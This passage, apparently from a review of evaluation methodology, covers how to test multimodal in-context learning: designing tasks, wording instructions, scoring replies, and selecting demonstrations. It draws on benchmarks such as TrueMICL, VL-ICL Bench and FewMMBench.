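Sudoku is too familiar to satisfy the benchmark's first principle. Without demonstrations, Qwen2-VL scored 88% on it and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 94%. Excluding Sudoku lowers Qwen2-VL's baseline by almost nine points, but its three averages are then 27.8%, 32.8% and 75.1%, so the conclusion about the images still holds.

Chen and colleagues also made a harder Sudoku variant that satisfies the principle. GPT-4o solved none of it without demonstrations and 91% with four. The researchers had noted that hidden extra rules about where digits may go would raise the difficulty, and such rules would also remove the advantage of knowing ordinary Sudoku. On the other tasks, GPT-4o scored between 2% and 33% without demonstrations and between 87% and 100% with four.

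Clock math has the opposite problem. It meets the requirement of being unsolvable without demonstrations, but Qwen2-VL barely improved with them and still couldn't solve it. The model might have failed at reading the clock, finding the rule or doing the sum. Telling these apart requires a text version of the same task, which is how Xue and colleagues built their paired tasks.

Chen and colleagues tried the tasks on 20 people, who generally failed without demonstrations and did better with them. They describe this result only in general terms, so it can help check whether the tasks are sensible but can't serve as a human score to compare with the models'. It also can't establish that a model is unable to solve a task without demonstrations, because a model may have seen far more puzzles of that kind than any participant. The only way to find out is to run each model without them.

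### DARA: turning up attention to images

Along with the benchmark, Chen and colleagues proposed Dynamic Attention Reallocation (DARA) because they had noticed that models give little attention to demonstration images. Attention scores determine how much each token influences the others, and DARA multiplies the scores of an image's tokens by a learned number. It uses a separate number for each pair of image and attention head in the first layer of the language model, so four demonstrations and a query need 5 × 32 = 160 numbers if the layer has 32 heads. The researchers fitted these numbers on each task's pool of 30 examples and left the rest of the model unchanged.

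The measured share of Qwen2-VL's attention that went to images rose from 28% to 46.7%. Its average score rose from 77.7% to 83.0%, and that of Idefics3 from 42.0% to 48.7%. The training used examples of the tested tasks, so it is a form of light fine-tuning, and the gains do not come purely from in-context learning. There were still smaller gains, of up to 4.7 points, on tasks that were not used to train a given set of numbers.

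The method did not help a newer model. In *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3% on 11 tasks both with and without it.

### Questions that give the rule away

Shabtay and colleagues also found that the wording of the question can weaken a task that otherwise looks sound. One original question asks for the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number, which tells the model to do arithmetic on those two numbers and leaves it only the choice of operation. When the researchers replaced such questions with a generic request to look at the demonstrations and answer the final query, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 78.3% to 44.8% on two TrueMICL tasks. It scored 99.8% when given the same demonstrations in words, so it was capable of finding the rules.

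They then tested several models with a generic instruction and averaged their scores over one, two and four demonstrations. They left out Sudoku because every model now solves it perfectly. On five remaining TrueMICL tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 76.1%, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.8%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.6% on the outlier task and 95.1% on palindromes, but 61.0% on naming characters and 36.1% on clock math.

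Operator induction, by contrast, is close to solved. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 97.9% with four demonstrations, though Gemma 3 27B reached only 70.0%. Clock tasks would separate current models better.

One result suggests that clock math tests more than clock reading. Shabtay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 23,578 synthetic episodes, each with a hidden rule. The training pictures showed polygons, abstract patterns, coloured grids, triangles with numbers and simple solids, but no clocks. The model's score on clock math rose from 12.8% to 62.8%. Before fine-tuning, it could probably read many of the clocks but was not inferring the rule.

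Even with the generic instruction and no demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B answered about a third of the queries in these five tasks correctly. In practice, "unsolvable" means that the model scores near the guessing rate without demonstrations, and the tester has to measure that score.

### Building a new task

Suppose a tester draws pictures of blue and red dots and defines the answer as the number of blue dots minus the number of red ones. Several decisions determine whether the task tests rule learning.

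The question should fit any rule. "How many dots are there?" would mislead the model, and "What is the difference?" would give away the rule. Shabtay and colleagues use the same instruction for every rule in their training set and never state the rule.

The demonstrations have to rule out other explanations. Suppose the task is to subtract the number of red dots from the number of blue dots. A picture of five blue dots and no red ones, with the answer 5, also fits "count the blue dots". A picture of five blue dots and two red ones, with the answer 3, excludes that rule but, on its own, still allows "count the blue dots and subtract two". Adding a picture of six blue dots and one red one, with the answer 5, excludes that rule too. The query should include red dots, because otherwise a model that had only learned to count the blue ones would also answer correctly. It should also use a picture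 that appears in none of the demonstrations, so that the model can't copy an answer.

The guessing rate depends on how the answers are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that has seen the range scores 20% by guessing. If half the answers are 3, always answering 3 scores 50%. Running the episodes without the images shows whether a model can exploit such a pattern. Shabtay and colleagues made a similar check by giving their items to a text-only model, which scored near chance on average.

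Finally, the tester should ask each model directly how many blue and red dots a picture contains. If a model can't count them correctly, the task is unsuitable for that model. If it can, and it scores near chance without demonstrations, a higher score with demonstrations is evidence that it used them to find the rule.

To select tasks, Li and colleagues started with Case II tasks, which make sense only with demonstrations, and discarded the ones that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, could already solve well. This keeps the test from being too easy, but it doesn't replace the run without demonstrations. A task can be hard for a small model because its pictures are hard to read, and a large model might still solve it from the query alone.

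Testers who write the hidden rule themselves can check the model's stated rule as well as its answer. Li and colleagues had models state the rule before answering, and used another language model to judge whether it matched the real rule. Models that stated the right rule more often also answered correctly more often. A model that answers correctly but states the wrong rule may have reached the answer another way.

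### What synthetic tasks leave out

The qualities that make these tasks good tests also make them unlike most uses of a multimodal model. The dots are easy to see, the rule has no exceptions, and every demonstration is correct. When a factory inspector shows a model eight photographs of faulty parts, the fault may be a faint scratch, two experts may disagree about it, and the model can already work out what to look for from the word "scratch".

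*Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026) includes a few-shot test closer to this situation. Its prompts contain one or eight labelled images per class from collections of factory defects, retinal scans and silicon wafer patterns. A high score on such data has obvious practical value, but it is harder to attribute to the demonstrations because the model may already know the defect. A low score may mean that the model couldn't see the fault.

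TrueMICL's character task is a partial compromise. It uses real film stills released after the tested models' training data ends and gives the characters new names, so a model has to learn from the demonstrations which name belongs to which character. But the stills are new only to models trained before their release, so the tester has to collect fresh ones for each generation of models.

Another option is to report both kinds of result separately. *MCD* (2026) evaluates its method on VL-ICL Bench and TrueMICL alongside SMMILE, a medical benchmark that draws on experts. If a model does well on the synthetic tasks but badly on the medical one, it can learn a rule from clean images, but the tester still has to find out whether it misread the medical images or lacked the medical knowledge.

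## Writing the instruction and scoring the answer

Even a well-designed task can give a misleading result if the zero-shot prompt is vague or the scoring is too strict. The model then does badly without demonstrations for reasons unrelated to the task, and it seems to have learned something from the demonstrations when they are added.

*FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. In three of its nine tasks, which test singular and plural, actions, and what a pronoun refers to, the model chooses between two captions, so guessing would score 50%. The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 15.6%, 10.4% and 9.2% on these tasks without demonstrations, and 85.6%, 94.4% and 90.8% with four random demonstrations. Initial scores so far below guessing suggest that most of the replies without demonstrations did not contain an answer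 the scoring program could read.

Most of the 84-point gain on actions must have come from the four examples teaching the model how to reply, rather than how to see who is doing what. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 85.6% on that task with no demonstrations.

### Four levels of instruction

How much a demonstration can add depends on what the instruction already specifies. The table shows four levels of instruction for the task of subtracting the number of red dots from the number of blue dots.

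| Level | Example wording | What the score without demonstrations measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | (only the picture) | Whether the model happens to guess the task and the form of the answer |
| Answer format | "Reply with one number." | How often a plausible number is right |
| Infer the rule | "The examples share a rule. Work it out, apply it to the last picture and reply with one number." | Much the same, since there are no examples to infer a rule from |
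| Full rule | "Subtract the number of red dots from the number of blue dots and reply with one number." | Whether the model can count the dots and subtract |

Let a(I, k) be the accuracy with instruction I and k demonstrations. The gain measured with no instruction then splits into three parts:

a(none, k) − a(none, 0) = [a(format, 0) − a(none, 0)] + [a(format, k) − a(format, 0)] + [a(none, k) − a(format, k)]

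The first part is the gain from adding one sentence about the format, without demonstrations. The second is the gain from demonstrations once the prompt states the format. The third is the difference the format sentence makes when demonstrations are present, which is usually close to zero because the demonstrations already show the format. Suppose a model scores 2% with no instruction, 20% with the format sentence, and 60% with four demonstrations under either prompt. The demonstrations add 58 points to the first baseline and 40 to the second. A tester who reports only the 58-point gain credits the demonstrations with 18 points that the four-word format sentence would have supplied on its own.

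When the instruction states the full rule, the zero-shot score estimates how well the model could do if it didn't have to find the rule. A low score means that the model can't read the pictures or do the sum. On the shapes task of Xue and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did far better with the stated rule than with demonstrations alone, so finding the rule was the hard part. If demonstrations raise the score even with the full rule stated, they are helping with something other than finding the rule, such as reading the pictures.

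The third wording best suits a claim about learning a rule, because it explains the purpose of the demonstrations to the model without stating what they show.

Zong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four tasks from VL-ICL Bench, giving five models a detailed instruction, a concise one or none. The effect was largest on TextOCR, where models transcribe boxed text. The concise instruction already gives the rule, "Answer with the text inside the red box." The detailed one also explains that the box surrounds the text of interest and requires an exact transcription, including numbers and symbols. With eight demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B scored 28.0% with the detailed instruction, 6.2% with the concise one and 6.3% with none. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 24.2%, 9.2% and 9.3%.

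IDEFICS-9B did better with the detailed instruction and no demonstrations (16.5%) than with the concise instruction and eight demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not make up for the sentences missing from the concise instruction.

In other tasks the pattern was weaker or reversed. With a single demonstration of an invented name, IDEFICS-9B scored 22.0% with the detailed instruction, 28.5% with the concise one and 37.2% with none. By five demonstrations, all three scores were between 55% and 60%. In operator induction, the detailed instruction names the three possible operations, which helped InternLM-XComposer2. With four demonstrations it scored 39.4%, against 18.3% with the concise instruction and 12.2% with none. The other four models' scores hardly changed. InternLM-XComposer2's scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points at eight demonstrations.

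So the more detailed instruction is a sensible default, but a tester can't assume that it is best for every model.

### Rewording the same instruction

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can matter as much as changing the level. The most extreme figures come from robotics. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) studied models that take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. One of them, π0.5, turned on a stove in a simulated kitchen 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". The success rate of a related model, π0, still varied by up to 61 points after developers had fine-tuned it on rephrased instructions.

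The robot models did 21 points worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, and searching for the best phrasing nearly closed that gap. Because the search picks phrases by their results, it shows what the models could do under ideal wording rather than what a user would get. Watts and Cui therefore also ran a fairer test, in which a language model derived ten to twenty rewriting rules from the scores of many phrasings on a few training tasks, then used them to reword each new instruction. On twelve tasks not used to write the rules, π0's success rate rose by between 16% and 27% of its original value.

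These models may be unusually brittle, since they learned from a limited range of commands. Models that answer in text show the same problem in a milder form. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 vision-language models under systematic changes to the question and the picture, and all were sensitive to them. Among changes to the text, long-winded rephrasings and swapping a word for its opposite did the most harm. The models handled simple rewording, such as turning a question into an instruction, better than changes that alter the correct answer. Changes that alter the answer are a fair test of understanding, because a model that answers "Is the door open?" correctly should also manage "Is the door closed?"

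Averaging over several wordings reduces the influence of any one of them, but the average can still be poor. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) used 15 prompts to ask seven models whether an image was unsafe, then averaged each model's probabilities. It compared these averages with a constant prediction of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the training split of the UnsafeBench dataset. The averages beat the constant for six of the seven models on UnsafeBench, but for only two on a second dataset, HoliSafe-Bench.

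A few-shot test risks an unequal comparison with the zero-shot condition. A tester who tries one instruction without demonstrations and then ten sets of demonstrations has given the few-shot condition more chances to do well. A fairer design fixes several wordings in advance, runs each with and without demonstrations, and reports the spread. If the zero-shot score ranges from 40% to 60% depending on the wording, a ten-point gain under a single wording is weak evidence that the demonstrations help. The tester can also legitimately choose the best wording, provided they do so on separate items. This uses labelled examples, as Alayrac and colleagues pointed out about Flamingo, so the tester should say how many.

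### Exact match and the judge

Exact match scores a reply by comparing it with the answer key character by character, usually ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. It takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it with the same result. It suits tasks such as operator induction, where a question might have "9" as its only reasonable answer.

Exact matching fails when a correct answer can take several forms. On VizWiz, for example, it marks "I don't know" wrong when the key has "Unanswerable". It can also mark wrong a correct answer that opens with a phrase such as "The answer is". Many testers instead use a pattern to search the reply for the answer, but this can also cause errors. A pattern that looks for the first capital letter from A to D would read "A dog is running" as choosing option A.

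The alternative is a judge, a language model that decides whether the reply means the same as the key. Zong and colleagues used both methods on the same benchmarks to measure how much of the usual few-shot gain came from learning the answer format. They tested models with zero, one, two, four and eight demonstrations on MathVista (mathematical questions about pictures), VizWiz and COCO (image captions).

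For MathVista, a language model extracted the final answer from each reply before the comparison. For VizWiz, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each reply meant the same as the key. The table gives each model's score with zero and with eight demonstrations.

| Model | MathVista, exact match (%) | MathVista, answer extracted (%) | VizWiz, exact match (%) | VizWiz, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
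| IDEFICS-9B | 0.5 → 21.0 | 22.5 → 23.5 | 33.2 → 41.9 | 35.1 → 41.4 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 9.0 → 22.0 | 21.0 → 23.5 | 24.6 → 35.1 | 31.5 → 37.3 |
| Otter | 14.0 → 19.5 | 20.0 → 19.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 | 23.4 → 24.9 |
| Emu2-Chat | 18.5 → 20.0 | 24.5 → 22.0 | 31.1 → 42.7 | 35.7 → 42.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 20.0 → 22.0 | 19.0 → 19.0 | 32.4 → 40.9 | 37.4 → 41.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 22.5 → 24.0 | 28.0 → 26.0 | 71.9 → 71.7 | 72.9 → 68.4 |
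| LLaVA-Next-7B | 23.0 → 9.5 | 23.0 → 10.5 | 54.1 → 0.4 | 55.3 → 2.5 |

IDEFICS-9B is the clearest case. Under exact match, demonstrations seem to take it from solving almost no mathematics problems to solving a fifth of them. When a language model extracts its answers before scoring, it gets 22.5% with no demonstrations and only one point more with eight. It could already solve these problems, but it wrote the answers in a form that exact match rejected.

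The last row shows a different effect. LLaVA-Next-7B was trained on one image at a time, and its scores drop sharply when the prompt contains several, whichever scoring method is used. Averaged over the other six models, the gain on MathVista is 7.3 points under exact match and −0.3 points with extraction. On VizWiz, it is 7.4 points under exact match and 3.2 with extraction.

The standard measure for COCO is CIDEr, which scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with captions people wrote for the same picture, giving rarer sequences more weight. All six models had higher CIDEr scores with eight demonstrations, by 14 points on average. When a language model rated the captions from 1 to 10 instead, five of the six stayed within 0.2 points of their zero-shot rating. The sixth, InternLM-XComposer2, fell from 6.7 to 4.6, though its CIDEr score had risen slightly.

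Zong and colleagues conclude that scoring by meaning almost completely removes the benefit of demonstrations. This is true for MathVista and nearly true for COCO, but on VizWiz more than two-fifths of the average gain remained. Some of that remaining gain could be real, since demonstrations may help a model notice when a photograph is too poor to answer from.

### How a judge goes wrong

The same experiment also shows why a judge needs checking. With two demonstrations on VizWiz, IDEFICS-9B scored 45.3% under exact match but 40.7% under the judge. An answer identical to the key means the same thing, so a perfect judge would never score a model lower than exact match does. Either the judge rejected some exact matches or the two methods accepted different answers as correct. Several other models also scored a little lower under the judge when given demonstrations.

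Scores also depend on the judge's criteria, which for COCO were relevance, accuracy, completeness and creativity. Demonstrations teach models to write short, plain captions in the dataset's style, and these may lose marks for completeness and creativity. This judge may therefore understate the benefit of learning that style, whereas CIDEr may overstate it.

The study is also not entirely clear about which model was the judge. The judge is GPT-3.5 in the main text but LLaVA-Next in the results, and LLaVA-Next belongs to the same family as one of the models tested. A judge may favour captions that resemble its own.

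Scoring errors distort a comparison of zero-shot with few-shot mainly when they change with the number of demonstrations. A constant error does little damage because it affects both scores. Zero-shot replies, however, are often longer and more hedged, and a lenient judge might accept "It could be a bus or a truck" when the correct answer is "bus". A tester can check for this by marking a random sample of replies by hand at each number of demonstrations. If the judge is wrong about one reply in ten, a sample of 100 will measure that error rate to within about six percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a badly biased judge, but not to confirm a gain of two or three points.

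### Ranking the options

With multiple-choice questions, the tester can avoid reading the reply altogether. The model assigns a probability to each token of each option, and the tester takes as its answer the option with the lowest perplexity. For an option c made of n tokens,

PPL(c) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | prompt, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) )

A low perplexity means that the model can easily predict the text from the prompt. The method needs no answer format, so a base model can still score well even if its written replies ramble. Dogan and colleagues used it alongside their pattern-based scoring because the patterns sometimes led to a reply being scored incorrectly.

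Ranking options by perplexity can favour text that is easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the picture. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2 and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The second option's total probability is 0.081, less than half that of the first. Yet its perplexity is 2.3, compared with 5 for the first, so it ranks higher. Averaging over tokens favours longer options with predictable endings, such as a place name that is obvious after its first syllable. Ranking by total probability instead favours short options.

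Ranking answer options by their probability favours common phrases over rare ones. A simple control is to rank the options again without the picture. If the model still picks the right ones, the wording of the options reveals the answers. Ranking also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, and it doesn't measure what a user would see.

Having a model write its answer and ranking the answer options can produce very different scores. On commonsense questions, Idefics2-8B scored 58.4% with no demonstrations and 64.4% with four similar ones when it wrote its answers, but above 90% with demonstrations when the options were ranked. The gap was wider on questions about the order of events, the hardest of the nine tasks for most models. Idefics2-8B scored 45.6% on these when it wrote its answers after four demonstrations, and above 95% when the options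 were ranked after eight similar ones.

Dogan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model ranks options well but generates answers poorly. They may be right, but other strong models score around 60% on the ordering task, so a score of 95% from an older model of ordinary size should also be checked with the control without pictures. Demonstrations similar to the query may contain answers that resemble the correct option, making that option easy to predict.

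### What FewMMBench found

Dogan and colleagues built their benchmark, FewMMBench, from 3,250 questions taken from existing datasets. The tasks range from recognising and counting objects to working out the order of events. They tested 26 models from six families, all with at most nine billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest systems. Each model ran with zero, four and eight demonstrations, which were either random or similar to the query. In a further condition, each similar demonstration included a rationale, a written explanation leading to the answer.

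| Model | No demonstrations (%) | Four random (%) | Four similar (%) | Four similar with rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 36.2 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 76.0 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 81.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 71.9 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
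| InternVL2.5-4B | 73.5 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 45.5 |

Instruction-tuned models gained little from demonstrations. Four random demonstrations raised some scores by up to about seven points and lowered others by up to about seven. Similar demonstrations had no consistent advantage over random ones, and eight were no better than four.

Only base models made large gains. With four random demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 18.4% to 62.2%, and the base version of xGen-MM from 15.8% to 38.4%. Both zero-shot averages are again below chance, since the questions have two to four options. Much of the improvement must therefore come from learning the format. Demonstrations still don't fully make up for a lack of instruction tuning, since the tuned version of xGen-MM scored 70.0% without any.

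Adding rationales to the demonstrations lowered the average score of the models in the table. Dogan and colleagues report that some models invented details that were not in the picture, or reasoned correctly and then gave a different answer. Others produced garbled text or repeated themselves until they reached the reply length limit. In the last two cases, the model may never have given an answer, so part of the drop may come from unfinished replies rather than poor reasoning. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-0.5B scored 14.6% on counting with rationales, which is below chance.

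The researchers suggest that step-by-step text may distract models from the picture. They attribute the losses to the models rather than the rationales, because three annotators rated the quality of 450 rationales at 4.0 out of 5 on average. But the same annotators judged only 82% of the final answers correct. If errors are independent, more than half of all prompts with four rationales contained at least one wrong answer, so flawed demonstrations could explain some of the loss.

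On commonsense questions, rationales raised the score of InternVL3-8B from 79.2% to 84.4% and that of the tuned Qwen2-VL-7B from 72.4% to 78.0%, although Dogan and colleagues write that rationales hurt every model on every type of task. Each figure rests on 250 questions, so chance could account for part of the rise, but rationales may still help on questions that need knowledge beyond the picture.

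Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one prompt template for each type of question. Because wording can matter a lot, the small differences between individual models are less reliable than the difference between base and tuned models.

### Following instructions and using demonstrations

Tuned models may gain so little because tuning teaches them to rely on the instruction and neglect the demonstrations. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) looked for this trade-off in image captioning. They tested seven models on COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps, drawing all the demonstrations from COCO's training images and choosing those most similar to the query. They scored the captions with CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr.

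One study compared two prompts. The plain one repeated "Describe this image" for each picture. The detailed one began "I am an intelligent image captioning bot" and explained how the examples were laid out. OpenFlamingo did better with the plain prompt at every number of demonstrations. The base version of Idefics2 also did better with the plain prompt at first, but the difference shrank as demonstrations were added. The tuned models scored about the same with both, which suggests that tuning makes a model less sensitive to this kind of rewording.

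Idefics2 was the only model the study tested both before and after tuning. The tuned version did much better without demonstrations, but with more demonstrations it levelled off about 20 CIDEr-D points below the base version. The researchers conclude that tuning improves instruction-following but can weaken in-context learning.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited to one pair of models, and CIDEr-D gives higher scores to captions that imitate the style of the references. When Zong and colleagues rated captions by quality, the gains from demonstrations on COCO nearly disappeared. The base Idefics2 might just be better at copying the style of the captions in its prompt, in which case the other model would have lost some ability to learn format rather than to learn in general.

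Zong and colleagues found mixed evidence that doesn't depend on caption style. On operator induction, base Qwen-VL rose from 15.0% to 56.7% with eight demonstrations, while the tuned Qwen-VL-Chat rose from 15.0% to 25.0%. With two demonstrations of invented names, the base model scored 79.5% and the tuned model 47.3%. But the tuned version of IDEFICS-9B did slightly better than the base version with invented names at every number of demonstrations except four. The trade-off seems to depend on how the developers tuned the model, and tuning may not always cause it.

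The type of training data made a larger difference. Models trained on documents that interleave images and text improved or held steady with more demonstrations, while models trained only on single images with captions got worse. LLaVA v1.5's score dropped to zero with eight or more demonstrations.

dos Santos and colleagues also replaced the demonstration pictures with black ones, and most models did about as well as before. Removing the pictures altogether hurt the base Idefics2 badly, probably because a list of captions without images looked nothing like its training data. The two LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP did better with captions alone.

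To look for an explanation of these results, the researchers measured attention in five of the models. With five demonstrations, the Idefics2 and LLaVA models gave the most weight to the short text at the start of the prompt, and much of the rest to the end, where the query image and the instruction are. The base Idefics2 spread some attention over the demonstration captions in its middle and final layers. After tuning, it seemed to ignore the demonstrations in the middle of the prompt from the second layer on, which is consistent with its weaker gains.

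InstructBLIP with the Vicuna language model instead relied on the images and ignored the captions. It was the only one of the five whose language model stayed frozen throughout training.

Attention patterns are weak evidence of what a model uses. In several models the opening text receives the most attention, although it may contain only "USER:". The distribution barely changed when the demonstration pictures were replaced with black ones, so the amount of attention an image receives does not show whether the model got anything from it. The scores with black pictures are stronger evidence, because they show directly that removing the content made little difference to the captions.

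### No learning, or no room to gain?

If a model's score stays flat from zero to eight demonstrations, the model may have ignored them, it may already have been doing as well as it could, or the demonstrations may have contained nothing it needed.

Some of the flat results in FewMMBench look like ceiling effects. Idefics3-8B scored 93.2% on action recognition without demonstrations, so it could gain at most 6.8 points, and it reached 100% with eight demonstrations. But a ceiling can't explain the results on questions about the order of events, where models had much more room to improve. With four random demonstrations, Idefics2-8B went from 42.8% to 43.6%, and Phi-4-Multimodal fell from 50.0% to 41.6%. In Huang and colleagues' terms, these are Case I questions, which can be answered from the query alone, so demonstrations of other sequences don't help a model that has misread the one in the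 query.

One common correction divides the gain by the room available, (a_k − a₀) / (1 − a₀). For the tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, this gives 4.2 points out of a possible 24.0, or 18%. For the base version it gives 42.9 out of 63.8, or 67%. The two versions end up about a point apart, at 80.2% for the tuned and 79.1% for the base, even though the correction makes the base version look like a far better learner. Four demonstrations and instruction tuning seem to have had much the same effect, which was to get the model to answer the question in a readable form. After that, both versions are probably limited by how well they interpret the pictures.

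The efficiency score in VL-ICL Bench has the opposite problem. It divides by the full scale from 0 to 100%, so a model's zero-shot score and efficiency can total at most 100%. A model that scores 80% zero-shot can't score more than 20% for efficiency, however well it uses its demonstrations. Neither figure can replace the raw scores with and without demonstrations, and the score under the full rule helps show how much room the model had to improve.

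A test of whether a model ignores demonstrations has to use a task that the model can't do without them. The tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B gained four points on FewMMBench. A Qwen2-VL model of the same size gained 41 points on Chen and colleagues' seven TrueMICL tasks, where the demonstrations supply the rule.

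## Choosing, ordering and counting the demonstrations

Once the task, instruction and scoring are fixed, a tester must still choose which solved examples to put in the prompt, how many, and in what order. These choices can raise a score without the model learning anything, because an example that closely resembles the query often has the same answer.

### Four ways to select examples

The simplest method is to draw demonstrations at random from the pool of solved examples. The choice doesn't depend on the query, so a demonstration's answer matches the query's correct answer only by chance.

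The usual alternative is to retrieve examples that resemble the query. An encoder such as CLIP turns every picture in the pool into a vector, and a program picks the examples whose vectors are closest to that of the query picture. Researchers call this RICES, for retrieval-based in-context example selection. Its main weakness, according to *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, is that similar pictures can come with unrelated questions. In one case the query asked about the store selling a pizza, and the retrieved examples asked about the type and shape of other pizzas. Retrieving by question alone can return unrelated pictures, because a question such as "What is in this picture?" fits any picture. On VQAv2 this method did worse than random selection.

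The researchers therefore developed MMICES (mixed modality in-context example selection), which uses both kinds of similarity. For each query it works as follows:

1. Compute one vector for the query's picture and one for its question.
2. Keep the K examples in the pool whose pictures are most similar.
3. From those K, choose the N examples whose questions are most similar.

The table gives their results for OpenFlamingo-9B, averaged over five runs. The COCO scores are CIDEr values and the rest are percentages.

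| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Random | Similar pictures (RICES) | MMICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 4 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| VQAv2 | 32 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| OK-VQA | 4 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 44.2 |
| OK-VQA | 32 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 46.8 |
| GQA | 4 | 36.3 | 36.9 | 40.7 |
| GQA | 32 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 42.1 |
| COCO captions | 4 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 100.2 |
| COCO captions | 32 | 100.5 | 109.1 | 109.6 |

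On GQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about a picture, four examples chosen by MMICES gave a higher score than 32 chosen by picture alone. MMICES also gave the best score in every setting for IDEFICS-9B. Retrieval by picture was less reliable for that model, scoring 91.2 on COCO with four demonstrations, against 96.5 for random selection.

A fourth method encodes the picture and the text together into a single vector, so the similarity also reflects how the question relates to the picture. Huang and colleagues used such an encoder, and on OK-VQA it beat a retriever that encodes pictures and text separately. Their formula also includes the answer of each stored example, which a tester should leave out because the query has no answer to compare it with.

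Retrieval also helped on some tasks in VL-ICL Bench. Zong and colleagues tried it on three of the benchmark's ten tasks, and it raised peak accuracy by about three points on average. On counting by attribute, Phi-3-Vision gained much more, rising from 18.7% to 36.5% with eight demonstrations, but random selection gave two of the four models a higher peak. Dogan and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for similar examples.

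### Similar examples can contain the answer

If the query is a photograph of a red bus with the question "What colour is the bus?", a good retriever will find other photographs of red buses, and their answers will be "red". The model can then answer correctly without using the query picture.

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, tested how far this explains the success of retrieval. They gave IDEFICS-9B 16 retrieved examples per query, then compared it with a weighted vote that uses no language model:

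answer = argmax_R Σ_{i: R_i = R} exp(S_i)

Here R_i is the answer in demonstration i, and S_i is that demonstration's similarity to the query. Each demonstration counts as a vote for its own answer, more similar demonstrations get more weight, and the answer with the largest total wins.

On the classification tasks, retrieval improved the model's scores by 10% to 50%. The vote did about as well as the model given the same examples, and both beat the model given random ones. Making every label equally common among the demonstrations lowered the scores of both the model and the vote. This suggests that the model relied more on the mix of answers in the prompt than on the content of the example pictures. The similar scores give no evidence that the model did more than the vote, though they don't prove that it works the same way.

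Voting explains less on open-ended tasks. On question answering and captioning, it scored below the model with random examples. Matching answers still mattered on these tasks. The researchers tested this by selecting examples whose answers were closest to the query's correct answer, regardless of the pictures. If the correct answer was "yes", every example had the answer "yes". This beat every selection method that did not use the correct answer.

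Baldassini and colleagues also counted how often the model's reply was identical to the answer in the last demonstration. They checked 5,000 items and excluded yes-or-no answers, which match too often by chance. With retrieved demonstrations, the reply matched the last answer on 12% of the questions, regardless of the number of demonstrations. For captions, the share fell from 24% with four demonstrations to 4% with 32. With random demonstrations, exact matches were extremely rare.

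Some of these matches must be legitimate, because the researchers had placed the most similar example last and its answer was often correct. They therefore reversed the order, putting the least similar example last. The model repeated the last answer less often but still favoured recent examples over similar ones, so position alone influences the answer.

A tester who retrieves examples should report the score of a vote among those examples' labels alongside the model's score. This takes a few lines of code, since the retriever has already computed the similarities.

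### Examples from another dataset

If retrieval works partly by finding demonstrations with matching answers, it should work less well when the demonstrations come from a different benchmark. Huang and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks they classify as Case I, meaning that the answer depends only on the query. TextVQA asks about text visible in photographs, and OK-VQA asks questions that require outside knowledge. They took demonstrations from either the training set of the same benchmark or the other benchmark.

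On OK-VQA and TextVQA, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the same benchmark, but very little, if at all, with more from the other. On OK-VQA, retrieving demonstrations worked better than choosing them at random when they came from OK-VQA, but worse when they came from TextVQA. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenFlamingo was learning little more than the answer format. Examples in a different style may even have made it less likely to follow the instruction to answer with a single word or phrase.

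On OK-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, did better with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones when they came from OK-VQA, but worse when they came from TextVQA. It scored 54.1% with no demonstrations. With 32 from OK-VQA, it scored 55.4% if they were random and 59.1% if they were retrieved. With 32 from TextVQA, it scored 52.8% if they were random and 48.6% if they were retrieved. One plausible reason for the loss is that a similar photograph from TextVQA comes with an answer copied from a sign or label, which is the wrong sort of answer for OK-VQA.

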